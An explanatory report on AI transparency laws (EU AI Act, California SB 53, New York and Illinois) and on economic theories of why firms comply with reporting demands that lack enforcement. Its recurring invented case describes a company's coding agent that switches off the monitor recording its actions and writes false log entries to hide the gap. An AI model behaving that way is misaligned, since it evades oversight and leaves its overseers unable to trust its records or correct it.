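# Do repeated reporting demands without enforcement make AI developers comply?

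## What is a reporting demand, and what counts as complying with it?

Since 2 August 2025, EU law has required companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market to publish a summary of the models' training content. For the first year, no authority could fine a company for not publishing one. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the European Commission's AI Office repeated the demand on 29 August 2026 in formal letters to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor joined its informal talks on compliance.

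A reporting demand is any request or duty to hand over or publish information, whether an authority makes it once, repeats it or lets it stand. One example is the letters from the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models (broadly capable models that other firms can build into many products). Such demands matter in AI policy because frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, hold most of the information an outsider would want, such as what went into the training data, what the safety tests found and whether a model recently evaded its controls. Outsiders have to ask for this information, and there is often no penalty if the answer is poor or never comes.

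### Promises, standing duties and information requests

Some developers report only because they have voluntarily promised to. Before any statute required it, the large developers had begun to publish frontier AI frameworks, which are documents that set out how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. California's legislature acknowledged this in the opening findings of SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI law, and added that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently. (AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, has the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).) A company that breaks such a promise may look bad, but courts generally won't make it publish.

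A standing duty requires reports at set times or after set events, without a fresh request. SB 53 contains both kinds. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Any frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

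An information request is a specific set of questions that an authority sends to a named company. The European Commission's *Article 91*, a page of its online edition of the AI Act, sets out the EU's rules for these requests. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company stays fully responsible for what they send.

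Under a standing duty, the company in practice decides whether a report is due. It has to notice an event, judge that the event meets the legal definition, and come forward. When an authority sends a letter to a named recipient with a deadline, the authority has already decided that a report is due, and it knows once the deadline passes if it has received no answer.

Real rules mix these types. The European Commission's *Article 53* obliges providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and to hand it over when the AI Office asks, which is a standing duty to be ready for a request. SB 53 made the previously voluntary framework mandatory, and a large developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law. But the company still writes the framework, so a company worried about the penalty can write a vaguer one. In Europe, companies may also sign a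 Code of Practice, a promise that the Commission endorses as a way to show how they meet the Act. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen (2026) in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, the Commission warns that companies outside such a code may receive more requests for information.

### Five ways for enforcement to be weak

Enforcement is weak when a company that fails to report is unlikely to be caught or punished, regardless of what is written in the law. Weak enforcement has several causes, and a legislature that fixes one may leave the others in place.

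**No enforcement power exists.** This is normal for voluntary promises, but it is also true of some legal duties. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model and to report incidents, but its penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained a model above the computing threshold must therefore report, but faces no fine under this law if it doesn't. Private parties can't sue to enforce these duties either. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that only the law's whistleblower protections carry a private right to sue.

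**The AI Office cannot yet enforce the rules.** According to a comparison of the main frontier AI laws by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, companies had to comply with the European rules from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office can enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The gap was deliberate and public, so companies could know in advance when they might first be penalised for not reporting.

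**The authority has never used its power to fine.** The Commission had held the power to fine these companies for 27 days when the AI Office sent its letters, which Mondaq describes as the Office's first use of its investigatory powers. A provider could read the maximum fine in the Act, but it had no past case to help it predict what the Commission would do. An unused power is a milder weakness than having no power, but it can last for decades if an authority never brings the first case.

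**The penalty is trivial.** New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws close to California's, and both require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contact persons. The civil penalty specifically for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. Whether a larger penalty is trivial depends on who pays it. For a developer with annual revenue of 20 billion, in dollars or euros, the EU ceiling of 3% is 600 million. The ceiling under California's SB 53 is 1 million per violation, so the state's Attorney General would have to prove 600 violations to reach the same sum.

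**Outsiders cannot detect the breach.** One of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If this happens inside the company, nobody outside will see it. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring will discover little and have little to report. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline can start once the developer has learned enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid the deadline by refusing to draw a conclusion from the evidence it has, but it does nothing about a company that never gathers the evidence.

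Raising fines helps when penalties are trivial, but not when breaches go undetected. The missing training-data summaries are easy to detect, since anyone can check whether a company has published one, but Europe had no penalty in force in the first year.

### Four levels of compliance

"The company complied" can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the one before:

1. The company files a report.
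2. The report is complete: it answers every item in the demand.
3. The report is accurate.
4. The company changes its conduct because of it.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. Tarn AI, a large frontier developer under SB 53, uses a coding agent internally. On 2 March, an engineer finds that the agent has switched off the monitor that records its actions and written false log entries to cover the gap. The agent was not being tested at the time. The safety team concludes that the behaviour materially raises catastrophic risk and so counts as a critical safety incident. On 16 March, Tarn sends a report to the Office of Emergency Services.

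Tarn has filed its report, apparently a day before the deadline. The report is also complete under the statute, because Tarn filled in all four items the statute lists: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

In the plain statement, Tarn writes that the agent disabled the monitor once, for eleven minutes, and that staff caught it the same day. The report is false, because the company's own records show nine episodes over five weeks and include a 10 February message in which another engineer flagged one of them. The report is also late, since Tarn discovered the problem in February. The official who reads it can't tell, because the statute requires the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. Meanwhile, Tarn changes nothing, so the agent keeps its permissions and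 the monitor still runs on a machine that the agent can reach.

California law forbids some of this. A large developer faces the same penalty of up to $1 million if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The Attorney General would need the logs or the February message to bring that case, and Tarn holds both. An employee might hand them over, and SB 53 protects staff responsible for critical safety risks who do so on reasonable grounds.

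The statute has fewer requirements for conduct. It doesn't require incident reports to cover causes or repairs, so Tarn could leave the agent unchanged and still file a complete report, unless its own framework committed it to particular steps. The EU's Code of Practice requires more. According to METR's summary, signatories must include a root cause analysis and the corrective measures they have taken or recommend, send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving it. But the AI Office would be reading the company's description of a repair, so someone would still have to check that the repair exists.

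### Why the figures usually stop at filing

An authority can count filings from its own records. Judging whether they are complete means reading each report against the list of required items, which redactions make harder. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what they publish, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as those same concerns allow. Judging accuracy means checking the report against evidence the developer does not control. Showing that a report changed a company's conduct requires knowing what the company did before, what it did afterwards, and what it would have done anyway. Each step takes more work than the last and depends more on the company's cooperation. A high filing rate can therefore coexist with widespread ceremonial compliance, in which reports meet the form of a demand but withhold its substance.

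Even the filing rate is hard to compute for incidents, because nobody outside the companies knows how many critical safety incidents took place. A year with no reports could mean that there were no incidents, that companies didn't detect any, or that they detected some and didn't report them. When the duty is to publish a training-data summary, an authority can list the providers it knows of and count those that have published nothing, which is how it can arrive at a figure like "more than 30".

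Official statistics from the new laws won't settle this. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed, but the underlying reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's equivalent starts in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, but these lists will show only who has filed.

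Illinois comes closest to measuring more. From 2028, each large developer there must hire an independent auditor every year to test whether it wrote, published and followed its framework. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The audit therefore measures completeness and part of conduct. METR describes it as procedural, meaning that it covers whether the developer followed the required processes but not whether its models are safe.

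### The main duties on AI developers

The table shows who must do what under the main laws. The EU penalty comes from the European Commission's *Article 101*. The details for New York's RAISE Act come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill as introduced in January. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois details come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the main penalties and dates for the act as signed in July 2026. AB 2013 is California's separate law on training data. Its summary in the state bill database run by CalMatters, a news outlet, mentions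 neither a penalty nor an enforcer, so those cells are blank.

| Law | What the company reports | To whom | From | Maximum penalty | Who may impose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Training-data summary; technical documentation and other information on request | The public (summary); AI Office and national authorities (documentation) | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
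| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Also serious incidents and, under the Code of Practice, a safety report on each model | AI Office | As above | As above | As above |
| California SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, incidents, summaries of internal-use risk | The public; Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation, large developers only | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
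| California AB 2013 | Documentation of training data | The public | 1 January 2026 | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | A court, if the Attorney General sues; the office itself for the daily penalty |
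| Illinois SB 315 | As New York, plus an annual independent audit | The public; the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As New York | A court, if the Attorney General sues; the agency itself for the daily penalty |

Coverage and deadlines also differ. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of general-purpose models of any size must provide the training-data summary. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model carries systemic risk, but they must still provide the summary. The Code of Practice sets incident-reporting deadlines that range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.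 All three states shorten their deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The last column is important because the Commission can fine a provider by its own decision, whereas in each of the three American states the main penalties depend on one elected official deciding to go to court. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also take steps short of a fine, such as evaluating the model itself or demanding corrective measures, and in serious cases it can restrict the model's sale in the EU.

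## Why would a company answer a demand it could safely ignore?

Economists usually start by assuming that it wouldn't. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice, in which people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. A higher chance of conviction or a harsher punishment makes offending less attractive. In the version for companies, given in *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), a survey of research on pollution rules, a firm complies if complying costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

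### The deterrence inequality

For a reporting demand, a company that thinks this way reports if

*C* < *p* × *F* + *R*

where *C* is what reporting costs the company, *p* is the chance that silence will bring a sanction, *F* is the size of that sanction, and *R* is what the company would lose in reputation by staying silent.

A company is fined for silence only if the authority notices it, decides to act, and wins any court challenge, so *p* is usually smaller than the chance of detection. But *p* also includes the chance of future penalties. For example, a provider that published no training-data summary during the EU's penalty-free first year risked a fine if it still hadn't published one when that year ended. The residual threat is the company's estimate of the chance that an authority will later attach a sanction to a demand it can't enforce today.

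Writing a report takes staff time and publishing it may help competitors, but the greatest risk may be legal. A truthful account of training data can give copyright owners the evidence they need to sue. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers may rationally break a disclosure rule because complying would put them at greater risk under copyright or privacy law. They are particularly concerned with California's AB 2013, which names no enforcer. They expect the state's Attorney General to rely on a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

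Suppose Tarn AI, the invented developer whose coding agent disabled its monitor, has an annual turnover of $20 billion and could face a $1 billion copyright judgment. Its lawyers think a truthful training-data summary would raise the chance of that judgment by five percentage points, so the expected cost of disclosure is $50 million. The table shows how likely a sanction must be before Tarn publishes, leaving reputation aside.

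| Sanction for silence | Size | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of California's unfair competition law | $2,500 | Even certainty is not enough |
| One violation at the maximum in SB 53 | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU fine at a tenth of the ceiling | $60 million | About 83% |
| EU fine at the ceiling, 3% of turnover | $600 million | About 8% |

The example leaves out several other reasons to answer. A court might count each day of silence as a separate violation, in which case a $1 million daily penalty would exceed Tarn's cost in under two months. Silence could also damage Tarn's reputation. If that lost it $30 million in contracts, only $20 million of the cost would remain to be covered, and a 3.3% chance of a fine at the EU ceiling would be enough to justify answering. The Commission can also restrict access to the European market. If Tarn earned $1 billion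 a year in profit there, a chance of just over 5% of losing access for a year would also be enough.

A legislature might try to make up for a low *p* by setting an enormous *F*, which would save the cost of more investigators. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average penalty they can expect, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. With a 1% chance of a sanction, deterring Tarn would take a fine of $5 billion, which is a quarter of its turnover and more than eight times the EU ceiling. Heyes gives several reasons why real penalties stay lower. Statutes cap them, severe penalties that an authority rarely uses can look capricious, and a firm can't pay more than it owns.

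The inequality also leaves out Tarn's option of publishing a vague summary. Suppose that would cost $1 million and copyright owners would learn nothing from it. Tarn will publish the full version only if doing so cuts its expected penalty by more than the extra $49 million it costs. This is an example of what economists call marginal deterrence, and Heyes thinks overlooking it explains many apparent paradoxes in how firms behave. The size of the penalty affects whether a firm breaks a rule, but once the firm has decided to break it, how far it goes depends only on how steeply the penalty rises with the offence. If the authority fines Tarn heavily for publishing nothing but not for being vague, it will get a vague report. Shen and colleagues describe how such a report might list thousands of data sources in no useful order, or give a category as broad as "publicly available online content".

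### Reports that incriminate the company

Incident reports often describe a company's own failures, but Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when it still makes sense to ask for them. Suppose the fine for a violation is 100 and a violator has a 10% chance of getting caught, so that hiding costs 10 on average. If the regulator charges 9 to anyone who confesses, confessing is cheaper. The regulator no longer has to find the companies that confess, and those companies face a certain fine instead of an uncertain one. Deterrence hardly weakens, because violators still expect to pay about as much.

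The scheme works only because of that 10% chance of getting caught. Without it, a company would lose nothing by hiding, but if it reported, it would still pay for writing the report and for any lawsuits that followed, even if the regulator waived the fine entirely.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried a discount of this kind. Under its Audit Policy, firms pay lower punitive fines if they promptly disclose and correct violations they find themselves. The EPA called the policy a success based on its record. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations firms disclosed under the policy with those the agency found through standard enforcement. They concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and disclosed cases were also more likely to involve reporting violations. The comparison can't show how many serious violations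 firms found and didn't disclose, but it makes the number of disclosures weak evidence that firms are reporting the serious ones.

Raising the penalty for a failure can make firms less likely to report it. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a firm's pollution-control machine sometimes stops working, and a firm that reports the fault also has to fix it. If the fine for the fault is too high, firms stop reporting and more machines stay broken. Similarly, tanker captains have less reason to report an oil spill promptly if the penalty is heavy and they might otherwise never be linked to the spill.

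Tarn has a similar problem under SB 53. Suppose an honest report about the disabled monitor would also prove that Tarn had broken its own safety framework, which is a separate violation. If Tarn reports, it faces one penalty of up to $1 million. If it hides the incident and the Attorney General finds out, it faces two. If we count only the fines and assume the Attorney General sues whenever there is evidence, hiding is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below 50%.

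### When silence looks like bad news

People with no power to fine a company can still pressure it by assuming the worst when it stays silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, now known as unravelling, in 1981. In a simple example, developers' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free. If they all stay silent, customers treat each one as a 50, the average, so every developer above 50 publishes its score. Customers then treat the remaining silent developers, who score between 0 and 50, as 25s, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

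Unravelling is complete only if a developer loses nothing by publishing. If a developer loses the equivalent of 10 points by publishing, unravelling stops at a score of 20. A developer with that score gets 10 whether it publishes (20 minus the loss) or stays silent, because the silent developers average 10. If the loss is 50 points, nobody publishes. Copyright exposure is a loss of this kind, and it is probably largest for the developers that copied the most.

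Customers must also be able to trust the reports. Shen and colleagues point out that the statistics AB 2013 requires, such as the approximate number of data points, are too general to verify with access only to the model. If a company can lie without being caught, it gains nothing by telling the truth, and sceptical customers will discount every report.

The argument also requires customers to know that the company has the information. They can reasonably assume this about training data, since a developer should know roughly what it collected, but less so about incidents, which a developer may never have looked for.

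Lastly, customers have to act on their suspicion. Shen and colleagues note that most developers train on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who objects to that may find no alternative. Audiences also disagree about what counts as good news. A detailed list of sources might impress researchers but also alert the copyright owners whose work is on it. Unravelling should therefore work best for results that are flattering and easy to publish and check, such as a high score on a safety test run by outsiders.

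### Harrington's puzzle

Companies seem to obey many rules that they would ignore if deterrence were their only reason to comply. Winston Harrington described this puzzle in a 1988 paper on US environmental regulation. Firms complied most of the time, even though the EPA rarely pursued the violations it found and the penalties it did seek were small compared with the cost of complying. Heyes repeats Harrington's figures for Connecticut, which in an average year recorded 800 known violations and imposed penalties in 21 cases. The average penalty was $221, so the total came to less than $6 per known violation.

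Harrington's explanation was that regulators treat firms differently depending on their record. Suppose complying with a rule costs a firm 15 a year, the largest possible fine is 10, and an inspector comes every year. If the regulator fined every violation, no firm would comply, because the fine is cheaper. Instead, it sorts firms into a lenient group, which it never fines, and a strict group, which it always fines for violations. A violation moves a firm into the strict group, and a clean inspection moves it back. A firm in the strict group that keeps violating pays 20 over two years. If it complies in the first year, it can violate without a fine in the second, so it pays only 15. Unless it cares very little about next year, it will comply every other year, and the regulator will never collect a fine.

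Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory Dealing* (1999) applies similar arithmetic to several rules at once. If complying with each of two rules costs a firm 15 and the fine for breaking each is 10, the firm breaks both and pays 20. But if the regulator offers to overlook one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts because it then pays only 15.

Both ideas could apply to AI. The Commission has warned that companies outside its Code of Practice may receive more requests for information, which creates something like a lenient group and a strict one. The AI Office also oversees the same provider's compliance with several duties, so it could tolerate a thin training-data summary from a company that reports incidents well. Neither approach would produce full compliance, and an outsider who saw only the tolerated violations might think the authority was failing.

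It is less clear how well these models describe real behaviour. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result does not necessarily hold when firms differ or their compliance costs are unknown. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory experiment in which participants moved between two groups with different fines and chances of inspection. Participants' behaviour changed less sharply than the model predicts, and a simple model in which people optimise imperfectly fitted it better.

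Companies may also worry more about fines than the average fine would suggest. Shimshack and Ward (2002) studied US water pollution, where regulators rarely impose fines, and found that fines significantly reduced violations both at the fined firm and at other firms under the same regulator. Companies apparently learn from each other's penalties, but an authority that has never fined anyone doesn't get this deterrent effect. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics have instead emphasised social norms, corporate culture and public pressure.

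The puzzle may be partly an illusion. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, argue that high compliance despite weak enforcement is a hypothesis rather than an established fact. In their Norwegian data, regulators were lax about minor violations, which were common. Serious violations were rarer and carried a credible threat of harsh punishment. Standard deterrence theory fits both patterns. Official rates can also greatly overstate compliance, because agencies tend to count a firm as compliant until they find a violation. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the sites officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

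### Duty, fair treatment and social licence

People also follow rules because they believe someone in their position ought to. Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, call this a logic of appropriateness and distinguish it from a logic of consequences, in which people weigh gains and losses. They argue that combining the two would improve compliance more than relying on either alone.

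The best-known evidence that people obey the law out of a sense of duty comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler, who interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). People who saw the law as legitimate were more likely to obey it, and this mattered more than how likely they thought punishment was. Their sense of legitimacy depended heavily on whether the police and courts had treated them fairly. The finding may apply only weakly to AI companies, because Tyler's interviews were with individuals and mostly about everyday offences, while a company's decision about a training-data summary goes through lawyers and executives whose job is to weigh its consequences.

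Companies would probably do some reporting even without enforcement. According to Heyes, when economists estimate how much firms report and then set every enforcement variable to zero, some reporting typically remains. He suggests that honest managers may explain part of it, as may employees or clients who won't tolerate dishonesty. Coercion might reduce this voluntary reporting. Heyes cites the economist Bruno Frey, who argued that people become less willing to do something voluntarily as others try harder to force them. If so, an authority that threatens companies over trivial omissions could lose some of the reports they would have submitted voluntarily.

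In *Shades of Green* (2003), Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and found that many had gone beyond what the law required. One reason was what they called the social licence, a mill's need to stay acceptable to neighbours, environmental groups and others who could make trouble for it. The cost of improvements still limited how far a mill would go.

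A company can put a monetary value on part of its social licence, which belongs in *R* in the inequality. A sense of duty is harder to value this way, because someone who feels it would report even if nobody else ever knew. Unlike duty, a social licence depends on other people noticing what the company does. A mill's neighbours can smell the mill, but nobody outside an AI developer can tell from using a chatbot what is missing from the developer's incident reports. Employees can tell, and so can business customers that demand evidence before signing a contract. These groups may therefore matter more to an AI developer than the general public does.

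### Do companies fail to comply, or refuse to?

Scholars of international treaties have argued for decades over how much enforcement matters. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that governments generally mean to keep the agreements they sign, and usually fall short because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply, or the changes take time. On this view, an authority achieves more compliance by clarifying rules and helping states meet them than by punishing violations. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, says members of this managerial school argue that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant.

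Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties and that enforcement has played little part. But they thought the managerial school had drawn a dangerous conclusion from this, because states choose which treaties to write and often agree to do little more than they would have done anyway. If a treaty requires a 5% cut in emissions from countries where factory closures have already cut them by 10%, every country will comply without any threat of sanctions, but that won't show whether they would make a 40% cut on the same terms. Downs and his co-authors argued that the more an agreement requires, the more a state can gain by cheating, and so the more enforcement the agreement needs.

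The managerial view is partly persuasive for AI. A developer may reasonably be unsure what terms like "materially increased catastrophic risk" mean, and a small provider of an open-source model may not have the staff to document its data properly. A company with Tarn's $20 billion turnover can't easily claim that it lacks the capacity to comply. It could more plausibly claim that the demand is unclear, but an authority can test that by publishing a template, answering questions and allowing more time. If the company still files nothing, unclear wording probably wasn't the reason.

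Downs and colleagues' objection applies most clearly to rules that turn existing practice into law, as SB 53 did with safety frameworks. A high filing rate for frameworks would therefore be weak evidence of how companies would respond to a demand that exposed them to copyright claims.

### What each account predicts

The table applies these accounts to a frontier AI developer that receives a demand with no penalty in force.

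| Account | What the developer does | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Reports if it is cheap; otherwise stays silent or files something vague | A larger or likelier sanction, including a future one |
| Self-reporting models | Admits minor incidents and hides serious ones | A real chance of discovery, with lower penalties for those who confess |
| Unravelling | Publishes results that are flattering and easy to check | Cheaper disclosure, better verification, customers who can switch |
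| Harrington's model | Complies some of the time to avoid closer scrutiny | Stricter treatment of companies with a poor record |
| Felt duty | Reports if its staff think the demand is legitimate | Fair treatment; threats may backfire |
| Social licence | Reports if people it depends on would notice silence | Publicity, or pressure from staff and customers |
| Chayes and Chayes | Tries to report, but falls short where the demand is unclear or difficult | Guidance, templates and time |
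| Downs and colleagues | Meets demands that match what it already does | Enforcement that grows with what the demand requires |

Demands that could seriously harm a company, such as one for a truthful account of its training data, are a better test of these explanations than demands that carry little burden or risk, which nearly all of them predict the company will answer. If deterrence dominates, companies should report shortly before fines become possible and disclose only enough to avoid one. If ambiguity is the main obstacle, they should report after the authority publishes clear guidance, whether or not a fine is coming. If duty or social licence matters much, companies that face the same penalties and similar burdens should still behave differently from one another.

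## What does asking again change?

Repeating a request for a report without new power to enforce it does not change the burden of answering or the legal penalty for not answering. It can still change what the company remembers and believes, and what other people can see. Some of these effects make a reply more likely and others make it less likely, so an authority can be worse off after ten requests than after two.

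### What a repeat can do on its own

Some companies forget to answer. Suppose an authority writes to 100 companies, of which 64 are willing to reply and 36 have decided not to. Each letter prompts half of the willing companies that haven't yet replied to do so. The first letter brings in 32 reports, the second 16, the third 8 and the fourth 4. Survey organisations generally see a similar decline when they send successive reminders, and it can happen without anyone getting tired of the question. Silence also becomes stronger evidence of refusal, since about half of the companies still silent after the first letter are refusing, compared with nine in ten after the fourth.

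A second request can also be clearer than the first if the authority rewrites it. If a company ignored the first letter because it didn't know how much detail to give, including a template in the second removes that excuse. Even an identical letter shows that somebody noticed the missing reply, and a company with many questions to answer may start with those it has been asked more than once.

If the authority publishes its letters, they create a record of refusals that journalists, customers and legislators can use. A company can blame one unanswered letter on an oversight, but it would struggle to explain six. Private letters put much less pressure on a company's reputation.

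Repetition can make reporting easier for a company's staff, since the first report is usually the hardest. Someone has to find the records, decide what to disclose and get the lawyers to approve it, and much of that work carries over to the next report. But a company that never answered the first request hasn't done any of this work. Repetition can also tire the people who do answer. An employee who gets the same question for the fifth time may paste in last year's text without checking whether it is still true.

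### What a company learns when nothing follows

Each time a company ignores a request, it also learns something about whether the regulator is serious. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a regulator is serious. A serious regulator has a 40% chance of punishing each ignored request, and a bluffing one never punishes anybody. In 100 such situations, 50 regulators would be serious, and 20 of those would punish the company the first time it ignored a request. The other 80 would do nothing, and 30 of them would be serious. So if the company ignores one request and isn't punished, the chance that its regulator is serious falls to 30 out of 80, or about 38%.

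This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence. After *n* unpunished refusals, the company's belief that the regulator is serious is

0.6ⁿ / (0.6ⁿ + 1)

| Unpunished refusals | Belief that the regulator is serious | Chance that the next refusal brings a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 38% | 15% |
| 2 | 26% | 11% |
| 3 | 18% | 7% |
| 4 | 11% | 5% |

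The last column gives *p* in the deterrence inequality. Tarn AI, the invented developer, would publish an honest training-data summary if it thought the chance of a fine at the EU ceiling was above about 8%. Its initial estimate is 20%, so it would answer the first request. But if it first sees three competitors refuse without being fined, its estimate falls to 7% and it stays silent too.

In this simple version, a bluffing regulator never punishes anyone, so one sanction would prove that the regulator isn't bluffing. More realistically, a bluffing regulator might occasionally punish a company, say with probability 0.02, because a scandal forced it to. Four unpunished refusals then lower the company's belief that the regulator isn't bluffing to 12%, and a sanction for the fifth raises it to about 74%. About six more unpunished refusals would undo that increase. If the regulator leaves ten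 refusals unpunished first, the company's belief falls below 1% and a sanction raises it only to 13%, so the company would probably treat the sanction as a fluke.

A company's belief that a regulator is serious falls only if the company expected a serious regulator to have acted by now. During the EU's penalty-free first year, a serious AI Office and a bluffing one would have behaved alike, so companies could learn little from its inaction about what would come later. The same is true if a regulator is known to write three times before it acts. Without such a timetable, every extra request gives companies another chance to see that nothing happens. A regulator that can't punish anyone may therefore do better to ask fewer times, although dropping the subject also suggests that it doesn't care much about the answer.

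### Adding a deadline or a new legal basis

A regulator can bluff more easily by resending a letter than by making a formal request with a deadline. Lawyers usually have to approve a formal request, and the regulator looks weak if it does nothing when the deadline passes.

Suppose a serious regulator is three times as likely as a bluffing one to send a formal request. In the simple version of the example, a company that has ignored four plain letters would raise its estimate of the chance that the regulator is serious from 11% to 28% when the formal request arrives. If a serious regulator would punish a missed formal deadline with probability 0.9, the company faces about a 25% chance of a sanction for ignoring the request, compared with 5% for ignoring another plain letter. But failing to enforce a formal deadline also damages the regulator's credibility more. If the deadline passes without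 a penalty, the company's estimate falls below 4%, whereas a fifth unpunished refusal of a plain letter would have left it at 7%.

Repeating a request under a new legal basis can also change the penalty. Under the EU AI Act, a company that might have answered an informal question vaguely risks a fine if it answers a formal information request the same way. The AI Office's letters of August 2026 were an escalation of this kind.

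### Letters to people who had not filed tax returns

*Reminders & Recidivism* (Guyton, Manoli and colleagues, 2016) reports the closest thing to a direct test of repetition. The US Internal Revenue Service took a sample of about 360,000 low-income people who appeared not to have filed a tax return for 2011 or 2012, and in spring 2014 it sent mailings to 200,000 of them, chosen at random. Some got one mailing and others got two, 12 days apart. Receiving a mailing raised the share who filed that year's return from 36.8% to 37.8%, and the researchers found no significant difference between one mailing and two. A year later the effect had disappeared.

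In 2015 the IRS sent new reminders to 30,000 people from the sample who had filed in 2014. Among the 2014 filers, 43% of those who got a reminder went back to not filing, compared with 47% of those who didn't. The reminders worked about as well on people who had also received the 2014 mailings as on people who hadn't, so there was no sign that recipients had learned to ignore them. But the mailings had little effect on people who had rarely or never filed before, and Guyton and colleagues suggest that these people may have deliberately chosen not to file. Of the people in the study, they are the most similar to a company that has read the letter and chosen not to answer.

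A trial in Detroit tested what the letter should say. Meiselman (2018), in *Ghostbusting in Detroit*, worked with the city's tax office, which wrote to 7,142 residents who seemed to owe city income tax for 2014 but hadn't filed a return. Each person got a postcard and then, a week later, a certified letter. The mailings differed only in a short boxed message, except that one version also enclosed a blank form. Meiselman's dissertation, *Three Policies* (2017), gives the share of each group that filed within 75 days:

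| What the city sent | Share who filed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| A plain request | 3.0% |
| An appeal to civic pride | 3.8% |
| A statement of the person's income, from federal records | 4.9% |
| A blank tax form and return envelope | 6.2% |
| The penalty for not filing | 10.1% |
| The penalty and the person's income | 9.7% |

The penalty was a fine of up to $500 and up to 90 days in jail, but Detroit hadn't prosecuted anyone under that provision for many years. Stating the penalty still more than tripled the response. It also drew a higher share of returns admitting that the person owed tax, at 52% compared with 36% in the group that got a blank form. Making a report easier to file seems to have appealed more to people who had little to lose from filing. *Tax Filing and Take-Up* (Goldin, Homonoff and colleagues, 2021) found in a later IRS trial that letters about free tax preparation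 also raised filing modestly.

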